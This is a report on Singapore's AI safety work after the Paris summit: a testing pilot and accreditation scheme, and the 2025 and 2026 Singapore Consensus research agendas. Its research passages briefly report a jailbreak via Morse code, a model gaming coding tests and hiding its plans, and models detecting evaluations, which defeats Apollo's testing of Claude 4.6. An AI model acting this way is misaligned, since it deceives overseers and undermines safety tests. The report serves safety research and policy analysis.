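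The pilot matched 17 organisations that had deployed AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms. About half of the 33 were based in Singapore, and the rest came from eight other places, including France, Britain, the United States and Taiwan. For example, Softserve tested a tool that summarises medical reports for Changi General Hospital, and PwC tested an internal chatbot for the bank UOB. Sixteen of the 17 applications were already live, though most had a person checking the output.

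Participants rarely found ready-made test data useful, except for checking whether applications open to the public produced unsafe content. They usually had to build data for the particular use. They relied mainly on human reviewers and judge models to assess the results. The AI Verify Foundation concluded that large-scale testing needs judge models but that people must calibrate them carefully, which was similar to the conclusion from the joint tests. It also advised testers to examine the intermediate steps inside an application as well as its final output. The main report is a guide to methods and doesn't give scores that would let a reader compare the 17 applications or tell how safe they were.

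The foundation continued the pilot as a permanent "sandbox". By May 2026 it had supported tests of 30 applications from 14 sectors, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Real applications. Real testing. Real trust. Real impact*. Later cases included a chatbot that helps junior doctors look up treatment guidelines and one that gives children emotional support. Mistakes in either could do real harm, so outside testing is useful there, though it has little to do with the catastrophic risks that worried the statement's critics.

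AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?* records that some of the pilot's participants had asked for a way to accredit testing firms. Teo announced an accreditation scheme on 18 May 2026, saying that organisations wanting to test their AI naturally ask "who can I trust as a tester?" (Teo, 2026, *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange*). The government planned to start the scheme in the third quarter of the year, and IMDA introduced it on 14 October (AsiaOne, 2026, *No single safeguard is sufficient*). On the same day, IMDA released a starter kit for testing AI agents, after reports of agents acting in unintended ways (Chee, 2026, *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents*).

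Accreditation is free and lasts 12 months. The foundation assesses a firm's technical skill, finances, capacity and commitment to doing business in Singapore. It warns that accreditation does not guarantee that an AI system is safe, and that an accredited firm's assessment of a system covers only an agreed set of risks at the time of testing (AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*).

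The scheme is partly industrial policy. Its operator belongs to an agency whose job includes growing the digital economy, and at least five of the six firms the foundation named as interested had taken part in its pilot. The accreditation may still have value, because the few people who know how to test AI applications would probably have been involved anyway. But that value will depend on whether the foundation ever rejects or removes a firm it knows well.

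### How the work fits the statement

Singapore's testing fits the statement's general language on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. It also fits the governance paragraph, which lists linguistic diversity among the questions governments should consider. It fits less well with transparency, because the joint test's results list the two models but do not show which got which score, so someone choosing between them could not use the results. Anonymity may have been a condition of cooperation, or simply a way to keep attention on the methods.

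The work did less to address critics' concerns about severe risks. In Paris, Teo mentioned loss of control alongside bias as a reason people distrust AI, but none of the three projects tested for loss of control. They also did not develop the capability thresholds that governments had promised in Seoul. The British-led cybersecurity tests came closer to addressing severe risks. Singapore's main response to concerns about these risks was the research meetings it hosted from April 2025.

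Singapore took part in the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the statement supported. At the launch in September 2025, Minister Josephine Teo "warmly" welcomed the dialogue and announced the Singapore Digital Gateway, which would offer the country's AI frameworks and digital tools to other governments (Teo, 2025, *Intervention by Minister Josephine Teo at the High-Level Multi-Stakeholder Informal Meeting*). She also spoke at the dialogue in Geneva on 7 July 2026 (Teo, 2026, *Transcript of Minister Josephine Teo’s Intervention at the Global Dialogue*). The UN had already agreed to the dialogue before Paris, so Singapore would very likely have taken part without the statement. Teo did not mention the Paris statement in either speech, or when she announced the accreditation scheme.

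Singapore did not help found the public-interest AI platform and does not seem to have joined it later. Current AI's *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (2025) does not list Singapore among the country partners of Current AI, a $400 million partnership that France, other governments, foundations and companies launched on the day of the endorsement. Eight of Current AI's nine country partners are also founding members of the platform, so the two are probably the same project or closely connected. Ten countries adopted a separate charter on public-interest AI that day, and Singapore was not among them, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Paris Charter on Artificial Intelligence in the public interest was adopted*. It is unclear whether Singapore joined the energy observatory or the network of jobs observatories, since the statement names no members for either.

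The platform is the best evidence for the view that Singapore's endorsement was only words. Mike Bracken, of the consultancy Public Digital, told Computer Weekly that Current AI had a mandate and funding, which is more than most of the statement's aims had. Singapore may have thought that its own open-source testing tools served a similar purpose, or that a French-led fund was a poor use of its money, but it has not said which.

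## The safety research meetings Singapore held after Paris

On 26 April 2025, ten weeks after the Paris summit, more than 100 researchers, company staff and officials from 11 countries met in Singapore to discuss which problems in AI safety research matter most. IMDA organised the meeting, the International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety, with support from MDDI. IMDA had planned for 50 people, according to the event's official page (Singapore Conference on AI, *SCAI*). The resulting report, the Singapore Consensus, came out on 8 May.

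### How the scientists reached agreement

Eight scientists planned the meeting: Yoshua Bengio and Tegan Maharaj of Mila, an AI institute in Montreal; Stuart Russell and Dawn Song of UC Berkeley; Max Tegmark of MIT; Luke Ong of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore; and Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Three of them, Bengio, Russell and Tegmark, had criticized the Paris summit.

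According to *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), the committee wrote a consultation draft that drew on the International AI Safety Report, an evidence review chaired by Bengio and backed by 33 governments. It also drew on research agendas from bodies such as Britain's AI safety institute, Anthropic, OpenAI and the US standards agency NIST. Every participant received the draft. The committee took comments in writing and in person, and the text went through several rounds of changes. Two IMDA officials were among the five writing coordinators, so Singapore's government helped shape the report as well as hosting the discussion.

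This method made agreement fairly easy. The draft started from agendas that many of the participants' institutions had written, and a researcher whose topic was missing could ask to have it added. The report also mostly groups topics rather than ranking them. It is good evidence that researchers in rival countries recognise the same problems, but weaker evidence that they would agree on which to fund first.

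### What the first Consensus covers

The Consensus divides safety research into risk assessment, development and control. Risk assessment means working out how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. One method is the uplift study, which compares how well people perform a task, such as a cyberattack, with and without an AI system's help.

Song and colleagues thought that existing tests were imprecise and could not rule out that a system had a given dangerous ability. In one case, researchers discovered only after a system's release that it consistently gave instructions for building bombs when users asked in Morse code. Song and colleagues also asked for ways to let outside auditors test a model thoroughly without seeing its parameters, and without the developer knowing which tests the auditors run.

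Development follows the usual steps of safety engineering: specify what the system should do, check that this is what people want, build it, and verify that it meets the specification. Even the first step is hard. One AI system, for example, found weaknesses in how its programming work was scored, wrote "let's hack", and passed the tests without solving the problems. When the developer trained it to avoid such plans, it learned to hide them. Control after release includes monitoring AI systems, intervening when they go wrong, and preparing society for disruption.

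The report excludes policy research. Song and colleagues call technical solutions necessary but not sufficient for safety, and they leave it to others to address what governments should require. This probably helped Chinese and American participants agree, since they did not have to discuss regulation.

The report's main argument for cooperation between rivals is that some safety research is an "area of mutual interest", meaning that competitors lose little by sharing it. Song and colleagues compare AI developers to Boeing and Airbus, which compete to sell aircraft but cooperate on safety information and standards. They think AI developers could likewise cooperate on risk thresholds, some ways of verifying a system's behaviour, and warnings that a new model could help criminals, since no developer gains from an accident that harms everyone.

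The comparison has limits. The report acknowledges that techniques for drawing more dangerous abilities out of a model may be too sensitive to share, even though testers need them. Aircraft manufacturers also work under regulators who can ground their planes, a difference the report does not discuss. AI developers face much weaker outside pressure to share what they know, and the Consensus excludes the policies that might create stronger pressure.

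The Consensus is far more specific about severe risks than the Paris statement, whose safety passage named only risks to information integrity. The Consensus has a section on loss of control and covers biological, chemical and nuclear misuse. Its first example of an area of mutual interest is risk thresholds, a subject the Paris statement had dropped.

But the scientists had an easier task than the diplomats, because a research agenda binds nobody and no government had to sign it. The Consensus calls for work on thresholds but proposes none. It also reports that experts disagree widely about whether loss of control is likely in the next several years. The participants agreed that the question needs study, which is less agreement than the word "consensus" may suggest.

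### Whether the meeting was an answer to Paris

Tegmark gave the best evidence that the meeting was a response to Paris. In *There is a global consensus for AI safety despite Paris Summit backlash*, he told Davies that "Paris left a misimpression that people don't agree about AI safety" and called the Singapore government "clever to say yes, there is an agreement". Davies likewise described Singapore as holding the meeting rather than waiting for the next summit in India.

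Tegmark helped plan the meeting and coordinate the writing, so he was well placed to know what its organisers thought. But he was describing what the meeting demonstrated, and he did not say that Singapore decided to hold it because of Paris. As a critic of the summit, he also had reason to present the meeting as a correction.

Singapore traces the conference to before the Paris summit. In *Opening Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at Singapore Conference on AI*, Teo (2025) welcomed participants to the "second edition" of a conference first held in December 2023, when Singapore launched its current national AI strategy. The first conference produced 12 questions about the future of AI, many of them on governance and safety. The official page also says the 2025 discussions would build on those questions, and it does not mention the Paris summit.

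The date also has an ordinary explanation. Many of the people Singapore wanted were already coming that week for the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major machine learning conference with some 8,500 participants. Teo said it therefore made sense to organise a national AI research week as well, and its programme included the Exchange (Smart Nation Singapore, *Singapore AI Research Week 2025*). The research non-profit FAR.AI also scheduled a safety workshop around ICLR. It gathered more than 150 people on 23 April, the day before the conference opened, and Bengio gave the opening talk (*Singapore Alignment Workshop 2025*).

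Teo mentioned the Paris summit once in her speech, as the place where the International AI Safety Report was launched. She then recalled talking with some of those present about models becoming less predictable and harder to evaluate. If those conversations took place in Paris, the summit may have influenced the programme, but she did not describe the Exchange as a response to it. *Strengthening global AI Safety*, an essay by IMDA officials, does not mention Paris and calls the Consensus a response to "growing global concern" that AI is advancing faster than people's ability to evaluate and govern it.

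Singapore had just endorsed France's statement, so its officials had a diplomatic reason not to describe the meetings as an attempt to make up for the Paris summit's shortcomings. Their accounts are therefore weaker evidence of the meetings' purpose than they first appear.

No public document seems to show when planning began. The undated official page mentions the International AI Safety Report, so the organisers probably wrote it in 2025, but they may have decided to hold the meeting earlier. They could also have decided after Paris, since ten weeks would have been enough for a committee to compile a draft from existing agendas. The growth from 50 planned participants to more than 100 could reflect frustration with the summit, or just the number of researchers in town for ICLR.

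Most likely, Singapore would have held a second conference that week whatever happened in Paris, and the summit made a meeting about safety more useful. Paris may also have influenced the decision to produce a consensus document, since the 2023 conference had produced questions instead. An invitation or agenda from before February 2025 could show whether the document was already planned.

Damazo-Santos (2025) also saw continuity, describing Singapore as a neutral hub that had kept working on safety while global attention moved between opportunity and risk (*In Singapore, AI safety was never off the table*, a comment piece for the regulatory news service MLex). A year later, Teo said that she and Tegmark had been discussing how "unexpectedly" timely the work had proved, which makes it a little harder to believe that Singapore had designed the meeting as a well-timed reply.

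### Who came, and for whom they spoke

The division in Paris only partly carried over to Singapore's meetings. The 2025 contributors include three people from Britain's AI safety institute, as well as staff from the Japanese, Korean and French institutes and the EU's AI Office. The 2026 report again lists someone from the British institute, by then renamed the AI Security Institute.

No US federal body appears among the affiliations in the 2025 report or in Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), the second edition of the Consensus. The closest in 2025 was an official from New York City's technology office. This fits with the absence of the United States from the joint tests that Singapore helped to lead, but it does not prove that the US government refused an invitation.

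American companies took part in both years, with staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among the contributors. The Chinese contributors in 2025 included universities and research institutes such as Tsinghua, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, but none of the country's largest technology companies. Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei had joined by 2026. This is a gain because a safety agenda matters more when the companies that build and release the models help write it.

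Some opponents of the Paris statement also became Singapore's partners. Several people from Tegmark's Future of Life Institute attended the first meeting, and in 2026 the institute helped run the secretariat with IMDA and Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation.

According to the 2025 report, its contributors spoke "in their individual capacities", so the presence of British officials does not make the Consensus British policy, and a researcher from OpenAI or Tsinghua could not commit either institution. Tegmark told Davies that companies wanted to share their safety concerns and did not have to share their "secret sauce". They could therefore attend while giving up little, which explains why they came.

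### From the scientists to the ministers

Singapore brought the results to governments on 28 May 2025, when Teo chaired a closed meeting of ministers and senior officials from 18 countries and international organisations at the Asia Tech x Singapore summit. She had told the scientists in April that she hoped their work would feed into the meeting.

Technical experts presented the three research areas, and participants acknowledged the Consensus as "an important document to drive future global conversations", according to *Summary of the Asia Tech x Singapore (ATxSG) Government-to-Government Roundtable* (Teo, 2025). They also discussed incident reporting and impact assessments, and stressed the need for government-funded joint research between companies and universities.

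"Acknowledged" is about as weak as "note" in the Paris statement. The summary includes no sums or deadlines and does not name the countries that attended, so nobody can later check whether one of them kept its word. Because it is the chair's summary, it is also weaker evidence of each government's position than a text they had all approved. But the meeting did put severe AI risks before ministers soon after a summit that had given those risks little attention.

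IMDA treated the report as a document to revise. Before the second Exchange, it supported a workshop in Singapore organised by Concordia AI, Safe AI Forum and the Singapore AI Safety Hub, according to the Hub's event page, *Singapore Consensus on AI Safety Priorities*. Participants were to discuss what had changed since 2025 and what the next edition should emphasise. The invitation was also open to people who had not read the first edition.

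### The second Exchange and its report

The second Exchange, on 18 and 19 May 2026, again drew more than 100 participants, this time from 13 countries. IMDA's *International Scientific Exchange 2026* cited growing misuse and the expected spread of AI agents as reasons to update the Consensus, and argued that countries needed to cooperate to make the most of limited resources. The updated Consensus came out in July.

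Its main structural change was to make societal resilience a fourth research area. In 2025, resilience had been a short part of the section on control. Bengio and colleagues moved it because a growing number of incidents showed that preventing harm was not enough. Resilience includes patching software vulnerabilities faster, screening orders for synthetic DNA, and reporting incidents so that others can respond.

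Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, are a large part of the reason. Bengio and colleagues estimated that they were 3 to 12 months behind the best closed models. Users can remove their safeguards, and nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded copies. If a dangerous ability appears in a closed model, society may therefore have less than a year to prepare before that ability becomes freely available.

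The tone on severe risks had also changed. In 2025 the Consensus said that AI systems' abilities to undermine human control were growing but still insufficient for a loss of control. In 2026 it described such abilities and behaviour as a major practical problem for safety testing. Some models can recognise a test and change what they do. When the evaluation company Apollo Research tested Claude 4.6, the model said so often that it seemed to be in an evaluation that Apollo concluded its tests could not provide reliable evidence of whether the model behaves as intended.

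This is a problem for the whole programme. A government that prohibits models above some level of danger needs tests to measure that danger, and a dangerous model that behaves better during tests would pass. The new priorities therefore include evaluations that still work when a model detects signs that it is being tested. They also include ways to check the AI systems that developers increasingly use to supervise other AI systems.

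The 2026 edition comes closer to policy, though it still calls itself a scientific consensus and "not a policy document". A new chapter sorts the research priorities by subjects that ministries deal with, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons, child safety and mental health. It says the science on sexual abuse imagery is already fairly mature and the main obstacles are standardisation, adoption and easily removed safeguards.

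Bengio and colleagues go further in the summary and write that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. They conclude that developers need stronger incentives and accountability to use those methods. This supports the people who wanted governments to promise more in Paris, because another list of research priorities, however good, will leave much of the problem in place if companies don't apply what researchers already know.

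A more practical companion report sets out ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents, including "least privilege" (giving an agent only the access its task requires), traceable identity, human oversight, and the ability to interrupt an agent while it is working. For each, it describes the relevant rules in places including the United States, China, Singapore and the EU, and methods that companies use. Some of the principles are already fairly easy to apply, but those for groups of interacting agents are less developed, and Bengio and colleagues treat them as a subject for further research.

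### Funding and policy since then

There is little evidence that funding has followed. At the second Exchange, Teo said she was encouraged by "offers of funding" for research projects that the Consensus had prioritised, but she did not say who had made them or how much they were worth. Singapore has set aside S$1 billion for public AI research between 2025 and 2030, according to The Star's *Singapore to invest RM3.3bil over five years to boost AI public research* (2026), but that budget is for AI research in general and does not seem to be connected to the Consensus.

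Singapore's diplomacy has moved closer to the scientists' concerns. In May 2026 Teo said the UN Development Programme was working with IMDA and the Singapore AI Safety Hub to connect the Exchange with the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Paris statement had supported the dialogue, so this work is one of the few direct links between the statement's aims and the research meetings.

In September 2026 the foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed a UN framework convention on AI safety. *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) reports that he thought it was too late to ask for a pause while the United States and China were speeding up, but that institutions able to set safeguards and standards would help. The proposal includes common rules, testing standards and possibly a new international body (CNA, *Singapore proposes UN framework for global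 AI safeguards*, 2026). Framework conventions are normally treaties, so this would go well beyond both the Paris statement and the Consensus.

The closest match is on incident reporting, which the ministers had discussed in May 2025 and the 2026 Consensus listed as a priority across every area. In October, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong proposed an international incident-reporting pilot at an online leaders' meeting hosted by Norway and Finland. He said countries and companies should share the lessons of serious AI incidents more systematically, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026). The scientists' work may have influenced the proposal, but incident reporting is familiar from other industries, and Singapore could have reached the idea without them.
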